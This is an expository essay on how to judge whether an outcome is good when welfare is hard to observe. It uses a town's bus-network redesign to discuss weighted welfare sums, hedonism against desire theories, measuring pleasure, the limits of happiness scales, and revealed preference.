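# How to judge whether an outcome is good when people's preferences and welfare are hard to observe

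## What has to be known before an outcome can be called good?

Many ethical theories judge an outcome by what happens to the people in it. An outcome, or state of affairs, is a way the world could be, including how each person fares. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain. Others rank them by whether people get what they want, or by whether anyone has violated their rights. The standard a theory uses to rank outcomes is its criterion of goodness, which need not be what a person consults when deciding what to do. These criteria are all hard to apply because nobody can directly observe how much pleasure another person feels, how strongly she wants something or how well her life is going. People also disagree about which of these matters.

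Well-being, or welfare, is how well a person's life is going for that person. A bypass can be good for the village it relieves of traffic and bad for the farmer whose field it crosses, so whether it is good overall is a further question. One answer is that the overall good is just the sum of each person's good. *Value Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) calls this the agglomerative theory and warns that making it precise would take much more work. Part of the trouble is that things can be good or bad for almost anything, including things whose good nobody wants to count, such as a tan line.

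### A town and its buses

A town of 50,000 residents has eighteen buses and must judge whether a new network would be better than the old one. The old network sends a bus down nearly every street, so almost everyone lives near a stop but waits a long time for a bus. The new network would put all eighteen buses on the few busy roads. Waits would be short and more people would ride, but some neighbourhoods would have no service. The two networks would cost the same to run.

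Apart from the population, this set-up comes from *Basics*, an explainer on Human Transit, the transit planner Jarrett Walker's site. Walker calls the two aims ridership and coverage, and argues that a town on a fixed budget can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. He advises choosing a split, such as 60 percent of service for ridership and 40 percent for coverage, but says "there is no technical answer" to what the split should be.

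Real towns face the same choice. Des Moines has had to make it alongside a 10 percent cut in service, according to Strong Towns' *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*. Even a redesign that helps most riders leaves some people worse off. TransitCenter's *Untangling Transit*, a guide for agencies, warns that some people will have to walk farther and that many riders may have to change buses where they did not before. So the town cannot avoid the question by waiting for a network that nobody objects to.

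### The weighted sum

A useful inventory of what a verdict requires comes from a paper about robots. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked what a machine would need in order to reason from consequences, and named four things:

- a way of describing the situation in the world;
- a way of generating possible actions;
- a means of predicting the situation that would follow from each action;
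- a method of evaluating a situation for its goodness.

Gips granted that prediction is extremely difficult, but he thought the ethics lay in evaluating situations. He observed that most proposals for doing this have the form ∑ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or goodness that falls to person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. Under these proposals, the best situation is the one where the weighted amounts add up to the highest total.

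To calculate this sum for the two networks, the town needs a description of life under each, a list of who counts, a number for each person on the list, and a rule for combining the numbers. Gips's list of who might count included strangers, people of other races, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. The town has to decide whether to count commuters from the next village who ride its buses, and people who will move in later. As long as the same 50,000 people live under both networks, the total and the average rank the networks the same way. If good buses attract newcomers, the two rankings can differ.

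The weight given to each person matters just as much. In Gips's catalogue, an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian weights everybody equally. Someone worried about justice might give more weight to people who are already badly off. Gips suspected that most people give more weight to those they know.

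The weight given to each group can change the verdict. In an invented example, 12,000 riders near the busy roads would each gain 2 points from the new network, and 3,000 riders on the edge of town would each lose 5. With equal weights, the new network comes out ahead by 24,000 − 15,000 = 9,000 points. Now suppose the people on the edge are poorer and the council counts them double. The gains and losses per rider are the same, but the weighted loss becomes 30,000, and the old network comes out ahead by 6,000.

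The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, including that only pleasure and pain have value, that everyone counts, that similar benefits count equally whoever gets them, and that the total is what matters. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so people who accept one need not accept the rest. For example, a councillor can believe that pleasure is the only good and still refuse to give everyone equal weight.

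This arithmetic assumes that a point for one resident is the same size as a point for another. Gips saw "a tremendous problem of measurement" here, and asked how anyone could predict pleasure or well-being "in a way that is additive, or even comparable". He thought the problem serious enough to make theories built on moral rules seem more promising for a robot, even though consequentialist theories look more scientific at first glance. A quarter-century later, Kuipers (2016) remarked in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* that AI and robotics researchers seldom seriously proposed defining utility by the welfare of everyone in society, because that is much harder to implement than defining it by the agent's own reward.

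Transport planners compute weighted sums of quantities that are easier to observe than welfare. *Redesigning Bus Networks at Scale* (Martínez Mori, Rangaraj and Roditis, 2026) models ridership as a weighted sum over pairs of origins and destinations, and coverage as an unweighted sum over the same pairs. The terms in both sums describe service between places, so they reflect people's welfare only on the assumption that better service makes lives better.

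### Four things the measure could be

There are four usual answers to what pᵢ should stand for. Three are theories of welfare, which philosophers divide this way following Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). The fourth concerns rights.

- Hedonism: a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life.
- Desire theories: a person's welfare is the fulfilment of her desires or preferences.
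- Objective-list theories: certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.
- Rights-based criteria: an outcome is better the more fully people's rights are respected in it.

To judge the buses, a hedonist needs to know how people feel while they wait, ride and walk, and what pleasures the trip makes possible. A desire theorist needs to know whether residents get what they want from the network. An objective list might include being able to reach work, a doctor and friends, even for a resident who never goes anywhere. Walker's test of a network, as Strong Towns reports it, is how much of the city a person can reach in a reasonable time, which would fit easily on such a list. Someone using a rights-based criterion would count the residents who are entitled to a service and have lost it.

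These measures can rank the same two networks differently, even with equal weights and agreed facts. Suppose we add to the earlier riders 10,000 drivers who never take the bus but live on streets that would lose it. Each would like to keep a stop near home in case they become unable to drive. Suppose also that none of them ever does, and that none would think about the missing stop. The figures below, again invented, show the change for each person if the new network replaced the old.

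| Residents | Number | Pleasure, per person | Satisfied preferences, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders near the busy roads | 12,000 | +2 | +2 |
| Riders on streets that lose their bus | 3,000 | −5 | −5 |
| Drivers on streets that lose their bus | 10,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Everyone else | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole town | 50,000 | +9,000 | −1,000 |

The new network is better if we judge by pleasure, but the old one is better if we judge by satisfied preferences, because under the new one a wish the drivers have about their own lives goes unfulfilled, though nothing in their experience changes. Parfit gives the example of a man who strongly wants not to be deceived, and who is deceived without ever finding out. His life is worse if his desires about his own life count, but not if only his state of mind does.

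A hedonist will object that a loss nobody notices cannot be worth a whole point. The objection has some force, because the two measures agree if each driver's loss is smaller than 0.9. The example shows only that the measures can disagree, but there is evidence that they sometimes do. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two hypothetical options they would choose and which would make them happier. One scenario compared a job paying $80,000, with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours' sleep, with a job paying $140,000 that required work at unusual hours. The two answers usually matched, but the study also found systematic reversals. Considerations such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life and social status helped to explain them. These answers are predictions about imaginary jobs. They show that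 people distinguish what they would choose from what they think would make them happy, but they don't show which is the better guide to welfare.

Rights can also reverse the result. Suppose 200 residents with disabilities have a legal right to a bus within reach of home, and the new network would leave them without one. Someone who ranks rights above every other value will prefer the old network, however large the gain in pleasure elsewhere. Someone who weighs rights against pleasure has to decide how many points of pleasure each violation offsets. If the new network adds 9,000 points, the old one is better only if each violation offsets more than 45, and it is hard to say what would make 45 the wrong weight for a violation.

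People choose measures of welfare partly for convenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, desire theories owe their present dominance to welfare economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which people's choices could reveal. That is a sensible reason for an economist to measure preferences, but it doesn't show that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well.

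### Forecasting, observing and agreeing

When councillors say that they cannot tell whether the new network would be better, they may mean any of three things.

The council may be unsure what would happen if it changed the bus service, such as whether the buses would keep to the timetable or whether shops would move to the busy roads. These are problems of prediction, which better models and more data can in principle reduce. But even with a complete and accurate film of the town five years after the change, the council would still not know how each person fares. It could see a woman walking twelve minutes to her stop in the rain, but not whether she minds, how much she minds, or whether she minds more than the man on the high street enjoys his shorter wait.

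Suppose the council also knew every feeling and every wish in town, on a common scale, so that both columns of the table were exactly right. A councillor who cares about pleasure would still vote for the new network, and one who cares about preferences would still vote for the old. No further fact about the residents would bring them together, because they disagree about what faring well means.

The subject here is how to know how well people are faring, and what to do when they disagree about what faring well means. Prediction is mostly set aside, though in practice it cannot always be separated cleanly from these questions. *New metro and subjective wellbeing among older people*, a natural experiment in Hong Kong, studied a metro line that had already opened, so nobody had to forecast whether it would be built or run. The study compared changes over time between groups of residents and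 still found it hard to trace a direct path from the line to older people's sense of well-being. The association was negative among those who wanted to keep using the bus or use it more. To say what the line did for a given person, one has to know both how she is faring and how she would have fared without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

A good deal of formal work on ethics assumes that all this has been settled. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studied how much computation various moral problems require. The analysis of consequentialism begins with the simplest case, in which an agent has a list of possible actions and access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers any question about an action in a single step. For each action, the oracle gives the outcome and its moral value. The agent goes through the list once, keeping track of the highest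 value so far, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

The town council has two actions to choose from, so it would get a number for each from the oracle and pick the action with the larger one. Those numbers already settle everything the residents might argue about. Stenseke made this assumption to isolate the task of comparing outcomes, and he remained neutral about what utility is so long as a number can represent it. He also noted that perfect prediction would not by itself make it easy to decide which outcome is best. In a variant with several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, he let the agent add them up, which assumes someone has already decided how much fairness is worth a unit of pleasure. The set-up is useful for showing that the search can become unmanageable once actions combine into plans, even with the oracle's help, but it doesn't explain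 where v comes from.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, examined v itself and called it perhaps the most vexing part of consequentialism. They took the common utilitarian version, in which the value of a state is the sum of everyone's well-being, and listed four difficulties. The most basic is measurement. People differ in disposition and in how they report on themselves, so it is hard, and maybe impossible, to compare their well-being meaningfully. Another is estimation. Even if we could measure living people's well-being perfectly, we would still have to estimate well-being in a world that does not exist, and it may depend on very fine details of that world. In the town, a twelve-minute walk might be nothing to a resident with a friend along the way and misery to one with a bad hip. Card and Smith thought it might be infeasible to value even a single state of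 the world this way, let alone a whole sequence of them.

Card and Smith also worried about distribution. Two outcomes with the same total welfare count as equally good, even if one gives nearly everything to a few people. Better measurement would not fix this, because adding up welfare discards the information about who has it. One can give more weight to gains for the worse-off, as the council did above, but Card and Smith pointed out that most such fixes lose the simplicity that made the sum attractive. Their remaining concern was impartiality, the demand that nobody's welfare get arbitrary priority. Critics have called this ideal subtly paternalist and blind to relationships and existing power, and Card and Smith noted that many otherwise enlightened philosophers had presumed to know what was best for other people.

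Card and Smith concluded that no evaluation function will be acceptable to everyone, and that choosing one is a political act. The bus example gives that conclusion some support, since reasonable people could defend either column of the table, but it probably doesn't hold for every comparison. They argued, correctly, that even a change that makes everyone better off will benefit some people more than others. But if every resident gained by every measure under discussion, and nobody's rights suffered, only someone who objected to the unevenness itself would have grounds to call the old network better. Judging is harder when some people lose or when measures rank the outcomes differently, and both happen in the town.

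## Can pleasure and pain be measured?

The figures in the pleasure column of the bus table, +2 for each rider near the busy roads and −5 for each rider who lost a bus, were invented. A hedonist can replace them with real figures only if pleasure comes in amounts, those amounts can be measured, and it makes sense to add the measurements. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have worked on this for more than two centuries, and they have made much more progress on measuring pleasure than on showing that the measurements can be added.

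### A unit of pleasure

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, told legislators how to value a pleasure. Its value to the person who feels it depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. He also asked whether it tends to be followed by more pleasure or by pain, and how many people it affects. Most of these factors involve prediction or counting people. Only intensity and duration describe the feeling itself, and duration can be measured with a clock.

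The remaining problem is how to measure intensity and how much duration offsets a difference in intensity. Bentham's arithmetic works only if some number of minutes of boredom at a bus stop is exactly as bad as one minute of freezing there. He assumed such rates exist but gave no unit for finding them. In 1871 an anonymous reviewer of William Stanley Jevons, an economist who also treated pleasure as a quantity, complained that the method required people to say that the pleasure of eating a beefsteak is to that of drinking a glass of beer as five to four, which meant nothing to him.

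Francis Edgeworth, an economist of the same period, proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. He borrowed the idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli, where Gustav Fechner had built scales of sensation by counting the smallest differences a person can notice. If a rider can tell apart four steps of comfort between a wet bus stop and a dry one, a shelter is worth four units to her.

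Measuring pleasure by counting just-noticeable steps assumes that every step contains the same amount of pleasure, for every kind of pleasure and every person. But the count measures how finely someone discriminates. A wine taster may notice thirty steps in quality between the worst bottle and the best where a casual drinker notices five, and it seems wrong to conclude that the taster gets six times as much pleasure from moving from the worst to the best. Edgeworth also thought that people differed in their capacity for pleasure. According to Baccini's (2025) reconstruction in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, he made that capacity depend on an individual's place in the evolutionary order, an assumption that few people would accept today.

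The idea still has defenders. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that people's choices reveal the limits of their perception, and that just-noticeable differences then determine a nearly unique utility function for each person. Counting these steps therefore yields a number, but the number measures pleasure only if each step is an equal amount of pleasure.

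### Adding up the moments

Edgeworth also imagined a machine that would continuously plot the level of a person's pleasure. The quantity of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. A century later, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Wakker and Sarin, tried to measure happiness this way without the machine. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), they first distinguished two things that economists call utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels.

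In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. When it shocks him, he gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His choices reveal no preference between them, although only one hurts him.

Experienced utility is calculated from a series of ratings that people make during an experience. Hospital patients can rate their discomfort every minute, and people watching a film can move a knob as their feelings change. Kahneman and colleagues argue that such private feelings can be measured, since loudness and warmth are also private and psychologists measure them routinely. They can do so because people's reports vary with the stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. Like temperature, pleasure also has a recognisable neutral point, at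 which things feel neither good nor bad.

The ratings then have to be summed over time. Suppose that a resident rates each minute of waiting at −2, walking at −1 and riding at +1 (invented figures again). Under the old network she waits 15 minutes and rides for 10, for a total of −30 + 10 = −20. Under the new one she walks for 12 minutes, waits 5 and rides for 10, for a total of −12 − 10 + 10 = −12. The new trip is better, even though it takes two minutes longer.

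Kahneman and colleagues worked out when such a sum is legitimate. Adding a stretch of neutral time to an episode must leave its total unchanged, which is what allows a comparison between trips of 25 and 27 minutes. Raising the rating of any moment must never lower the total. And replacing part of an episode with something better must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after it. They proved that these three conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

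∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the rating at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and that leaves zero at zero.

The ratings only have to put moments in order and mark the neutral point. The function v turns them into amounts, so the comparison between trips can depend on v. Suppose that waiting is only slightly worse than walking, so that v turns −2 into −1.1 and leaves −1 and +1 alone. The old trip now totals −6.5 and the new one −7.5, so the old trip is better, although her ratings are the same as in the first calculation. Adding raw ratings, as that calculation did, requires the further condition that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, so that raising two episodes by the same number of points for the same length of time never changes which is better.

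To find v, someone still has to say how many minutes of walking are as bad as one minute of waiting, which is Bentham's question again. The theorem guarantees only that a scale exists if a person's answers to such questions satisfy its conditions.

The condition about replacing parts is the most demanding. A strenuous walk can be a treat after a morning at a desk but a chore after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the ratings already include such effects, because people rate how they feel during the walk, not the walk in the abstract. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 response, splits the condition into two requirements. The measure must capture everything relevant about each moment, and the episode must be independent of others it might be combined with. Episodes that meet both requirements may be hard to find. A routine bus trip probably comes close, but missing a bus and,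 as a result, a job interview does not.

The order of moments does not affect the total, so a day that goes from misery to joy has the same total as a day with the same moments in reverse. The scale must also keep the same meaning over the whole period. Kahneman and colleagues concede that it probably would not if we compared a person's experiences as a baby with her experiences as an adult.

### What patients remember

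Hardly anyone records feelings minute by minute, because it is much easier to ask people afterwards how they felt. But they may not add up their feelings correctly from memory.

Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 154 patients who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, at a time when the procedure was often painful. As Kahneman and colleagues describe the study, the patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain on a ten-point scale. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13. Duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with the overall rating, although longer procedures should have been rated worse if memory added up the pain of each moment. The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the last moments had a correlation of 0.67 with the overall rating. Kahneman called this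 the peak-end rule.

With a correlation of 0.67, the rule accounts for a little under half of the variation between patients. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003) reports more striking evidence from a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after finishing the examination. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come just before. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 on a ten-point scale against 4.9 for the others. The difference is modest, but the extra time only added discomfort, so if patients had summed their discomfort correctly, they would have rated the longer procedure as more unpleasant.

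Another experiment makes it harder to believe the patients were right that a bad experience with a gentle ending is better than a shorter one that ends badly. Thirty-two people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Most could say correctly how long each had lasted. Yet when people compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always preferred the short one. They cared about the extra pain but overlooked it when they chose by comparing memories.

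These episodes were brief, and the participants had nothing to do but endure them, so memories of a year of commuting may work differently. Still, a council that relies on an end-of-year questionnaire should expect the answers to reflect the worst wait and the most recent trips, and it could easily miss a large fall in total waiting time. Asking riders at random moments during the year how they feel would give a better record of their experience.

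### What the numbers on a scale are worth

Most evidence about how people feel comes from single survey questions with a few possible answers. People rate either how happy they are or how satisfied they are with their lives. A life satisfaction rating is a judgement about a life rather than a report of pleasure, but doing arithmetic with either kind of rating raises the same difficulty.

Suppose that both people in group A answer 6 on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, and that the two people in group B answer 3 and 8. Group A has the higher mean, 6 against 5.5. But if an 8 stands for twice as much happiness as a 6, and we count it as 12 while leaving the 3 and the 6 alone, group B's mean rises to 7.5 and group B is ahead. The answers and their order haven't changed. With the 3 and the 6 fixed, group B is ahead whenever an 8 counts as more than 9. If group B had answered 7 and 8, no rescaling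 that keeps the answers in order could put it behind, because both of its answers would be above 6.

Bond and Lang (2014) showed how general the problem is in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. They start with surveys that offer three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Each person's happiness lies on a continuous scale, and two cutoffs, the same for everybody, determine her answer. A researcher can set the cutoffs at 0 and 1, assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and calculate each group's mean and standard deviation from its answers.

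Even this can give odd results. In one of their examples, 20 percent of group A are very happy, 25 percent are pretty happy and 55 percent are not too happy. In group B the shares are 15, 30 and 55 percent. Group A looks happier, but its estimated mean is lower, at −0.18 compared with −0.14 for group B. Group A's larger share of very happy people implies a wider curve, and because more than half of the group gave the lowest answer, a wider curve has a lower mean.

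The general argument depends on the two groups' standard deviations. Unless these are exactly equal, which practically never happens, neither group is ahead along the whole scale. Stretching part of the scale can then reverse which group has the higher mean, and the stretched scale fits the survey answers just as well. For example, if one group has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.6, and another has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the first is happier on average. But if true happiness is eᵘ, where u is the original number, each group's mean becomes e^(μ + σ²/2), which is about 2.18 for the first group and 2.27 for the second.

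In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. The findings may still be true, but the survey answers alone don't establish them. Other evidence can help, as with Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang found that its estimated effect on happiness depended on the assumed distribution, but they accepted strong evidence that it had reduced symptoms of depression.

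Economists had thought this worry settled, but the evidence for that was weaker than it looked. An influential comparison in 2004 found that it made little difference whether the answers were treated as amounts or only as ordered categories. Fabian and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard methods for ordered answers make a closely related assumption. When reported satisfaction follows a bell curve, assuming that underlying satisfaction also follows one amounts to assuming equal steps between answers.

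A better reply is that some stretches are much more plausible than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they updated in June 2026, put a number on this. They take the gaps between neighbouring answers and define

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible).

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. In the example with groups A and B, making an 8 worth 12 while every other step stays the same size gives a C of about 0.19. The smallest distortion that would make the two groups equal has a C of about 0.05.

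To learn how much distortion is realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked British and American adults to place the answers from 0 to 10 along a line, spacing them to match how they had understood the scale. Among the 883 who passed the checks, C averaged 0.17. About a third said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. So the reversal in the four-person example requires less distortion than people ordinarily report.

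Published research holds up better. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 percent of the estimates can change sign, for example from harmful to beneficial, if any stretch is allowed, and roughly 25 percent can if C is limited to about 0.2. Within that limit, almost none of the main results that were originally statistically significant can be reversed.

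The sizes of effects are far less certain. Using American data on 1.2 million people, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of well-being from unemployment. Assuming equal steps, the answer was about $226,000 a year, but with a C of 0.2 it could be anything from $186,000 to $312,000. In the bus example, survey answers could give the council good grounds to believe that longer waits make people less satisfied, but much weaker grounds to believe that one rider's loss is two and a half times as large as another's gain. The council needs comparisons of that kind to calculate the weighted sum.

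There is also some doubt about what the slider task measures. The sliders started in random positions, which alone would have given an average C of about 0.3, so 0.17 is further from perfect spacing than it may sound. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave somewhat lower figures. But Bond and Lang had already objected to comparing happiness with height, because everyone accepts the spacing of centimetres, whereas with happiness it is as if people could not agree whether to use centimetres or their logarithm.

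If the differences between levels of happiness have no true sizes, totals of pleasure are meaningless, and evidence about how people read the scale can't change that. Kahneman's approach can give these differences a meaning for episodes with a duration, by counting a minute at −2 as twice as bad as a minute at −1 if it is as bad as two minutes at −1. It is much less clear what the differences would mean when people rate their life as a whole.

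### When people use the scale differently

People may also differ in what they mean by a 7. The discussion so far has assumed that everyone uses the same scale, even if its points are unevenly spaced. Bond and Lang (2019) tested whether different groups used the same cutoffs between ratings, and consistently rejected that hypothesis.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for a way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. They asked 3,358 people to rate their lives from 0 to 100. They also asked calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is. People who gave high numbers to circles and similar pictures tended to rate their lives highly too. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with well-being, so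 some of the variation in life ratings must come from a habit of giving high numbers.

They found that two numbers describe fairly well how a person uses a rating scale. A "shifter" moves all her answers up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose the average person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70, and one man rates them at 45, 55 and 65. Each of his answers equals 30 plus half of the average person's, so his shifter is 30 and his stretcher is one half. If he rates his life at 50, the average person in his position would rate it at 40.

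The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as income and age, because people used the scale in similar ways around the typical answer. It did change several results about anxiety. It had its largest effect on inequality, where allowing for scale use and random error cut the variation in well-being between people by more than half. The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for questions about their lives as for questions about circles. The authors estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is shared across questions in this way, so the correction misses a good deal. It also corrects only the reports, and doesn't settle whether one person's feelings can be weighed against another's.

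Some people use only a few focal answers, such as 0, 5 and 10, a habit that does not fit the pattern of shifting and stretching. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education strongly predicts who does this. Ignoring the habit distorts comparisons, and Barrington-Leigh argues that this distortion helps explain why education has seemed to add little or nothing to life satisfaction once researchers adjust for income.

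### Getting used to it, or grading more strictly

The meaning of a 7 can also change for the same person. Suppose a resident rates her life at 7, drops to 5 after losing her bus stop, and is back at 7 two years later. She may have adapted and feel as well as before. Or she may still be worse off but expect less of life, and so rate as a 7 what she would once have rated as a 5, which is known as rescaling.

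A person's happiness scores cannot show whether her expectations change how she feels or only how she turns the feeling into a number. Prati and Senik (2026) show in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that both explanations produce identical data.

Prati and Senik also ask people how satisfied they remember being in the past. Suppose the resident answers 7 both before and after the change, but now says she was at 9 before it. If she remembers correctly, a 7 on her old scale is a 9 on her new one, and she is worse off than her two answers suggest. Today's 7 equals an old 5 if the whole scale slid by two points, or about 5.4 (7 × 7/9) if the bottom stayed put and the scale shrank.

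In the United States, reported life satisfaction stayed roughly flat for decades while incomes grew, but after the correction it rises substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. In Ukraine, people reported about the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show a marked decline after the Russian invasion.

The method works only if people remember how they felt, and the colonoscopy patients give us reason to doubt that they do. Prati and Senik allow for errors in memory, but they assume that the average error is the same however far back people look. In earlier work, they had found that happy people remember more improvement than they reported at the time, while unhappy people exaggerate how much things have got worse. The resident's remembered 9 could therefore reflect nostalgia for her bus stop rather than how she felt at the time.

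People have drawn opposite conclusions from similar evidence. In a German survey, participants chose which of nine simple pictures best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the years. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that their choices fit well with the answers they had given at the time, and takes this as a sign that their use of the satisfaction scale had not changed much.

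Behaviour may be a better test than memory. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, another post on the forum, argues that if scales were stretching, answers should become worse at predicting the big decisions that unhappy people make. It presents its results as some evidence that people really aren't getting happier. However, the effect of major life events on reported happiness in Germany fell by about 35 percent between 1991 and 2022, which could mean either that the scale stretched or that people became better at coping with such events. For now, a council that sees scores recover after a change to the buses should not assume that the harm has gone.

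### People who cannot answer

Babies have feelings that a questionnaire cannot measure. The same may be true of some patients who are awake after a severe brain injury but do not respond to anyone.

One option is to have an observer judge how someone feels. In the colonoscopy study, 53 patients gave no ratings during the procedure, and an observer estimated their discomfort every minute. The peak-end average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own ratings afterwards, so observers can evidently tell a lot about a patient's discomfort. But the researchers could check this only because the patients could speak. Doctors and nurses judge a newborn's pain from crying, movement and facial expression, and they can't check their judgments against the baby's own rating later. A baby who is sedated or too ill to cry may be in pain but look comfortable.

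Brain activity may give some evidence of pain without relying on a person's answer. Wager and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, scanned healthy adults and found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied painful heat. In new volunteers, the pattern separated painful heat from harmless warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of 93 percent. In another group, an opioid painkiller weakened the pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature*, tried to predict who would suffer more pain. They gave 150 healthy adults an injection that makes the jaw muscle sore for weeks, and combined two measures of brain activity to distinguish people with high sensitivity to pain from people with low sensitivity. In a group held back for testing, the combined measure would identify the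 more sensitive person in a pair, one of each kind, about 88 percent of the time.

The researchers identified these patterns by comparing brain activity with what people said about their pain. To use them on a newborn, one has to assume that a pattern means the same thing in a baby's brain as in an adult's. Kahneman and colleagues doubted a similar assumption, that the scale is constant, for this same comparison.

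A brain scan can sometimes reveal that an unresponsive patient is able to answer questions. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien et al., 2024) reports on 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. When asked to do things such as imagine playing tennis, 60 of them showed brain activity indicating that they were following the instructions. This doesn't measure pain, but a patient who can follow such an instruction might be able to answer yes or no in the same way, and a doctor could then ask whether anything hurts. Among the other 181 patients, the test cannot distinguish any who felt nothing from any who were in pain but unable to follow the instructions.

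## Do people's choices show what they want?

Since reports of feelings are so hard to turn into amounts, the town council might prefer to watch what residents do. If a woman who could walk takes the bus instead, that looks like good evidence that she wants to take it, and the council doesn't have to ask how happy she is.

Economists also turned from feelings to choices in the twentieth century. Feelings are private, but as Sevilla (2009) points out in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, anyone can see what a stranger orders in a restaurant, what he buys and which job he takes.

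Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Some go further and hold that preferences "are just patterns in choice-behavior", as Beck (2024) puts it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism. The opposing view, mentalism, holds that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody can observe them directly. Dietrich and List say that behaviourism is still the orthodoxy in economics, though psychologists gave it up long ago.

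Choices can mislead the council if they are only evidence of what people want. They can't if wanting something just means choosing it, but then it is harder to see why giving people what they choose should be good for them.

### From purchases to a ranking

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the central rule in 1938. If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should never buy the second when she can afford the first.

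Suppose a resident spends $40 a week on travel. When a bus trip costs $2 and a taxi ride costs $8, she takes 12 bus trips and 2 taxi rides. She could have had 4 of each for the same money, so an observer infers that she prefers 12 and 2 to 4 and 4. Later the bus fare rises to $4, the taxi fare falls to $6, and she takes 4 of each. This fits the inferred ranking, because 12 and 2 would now cost $60. But if the old fares returned and she still took 4 of each, no fixed ranking could explain both choices at those fares, unless she liked the two bundles equally.

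An observer can also infer preferences by linking purchases. Someone who picks A over B and B over C presumably ranks A above C, even if nobody has seen her choose between them. With many goods, this requires a stronger rule that excludes circles of any length, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. If her purchases follow this rule, and the observer sees enough of them at different prices, he can work out most of her ranking without asking her.

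The ranking is only ordinal, so it doesn't provide the numbers needed for the weighted sum. Choices between gambles can provide more information. Suppose a resident is indifferent between keeping the old bus network for certain and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the new network and a 25 percent chance of no buses at all. The possible gain multiplied by 0.75 must then equal the possible loss multiplied by 0.25, so moving from the old network to the new one is worth a third as much to her as moving from no buses to the old network. As Sevilla explains, this measures her welfare only on the further assumption that she gambles so as to maximise her expected welfare.

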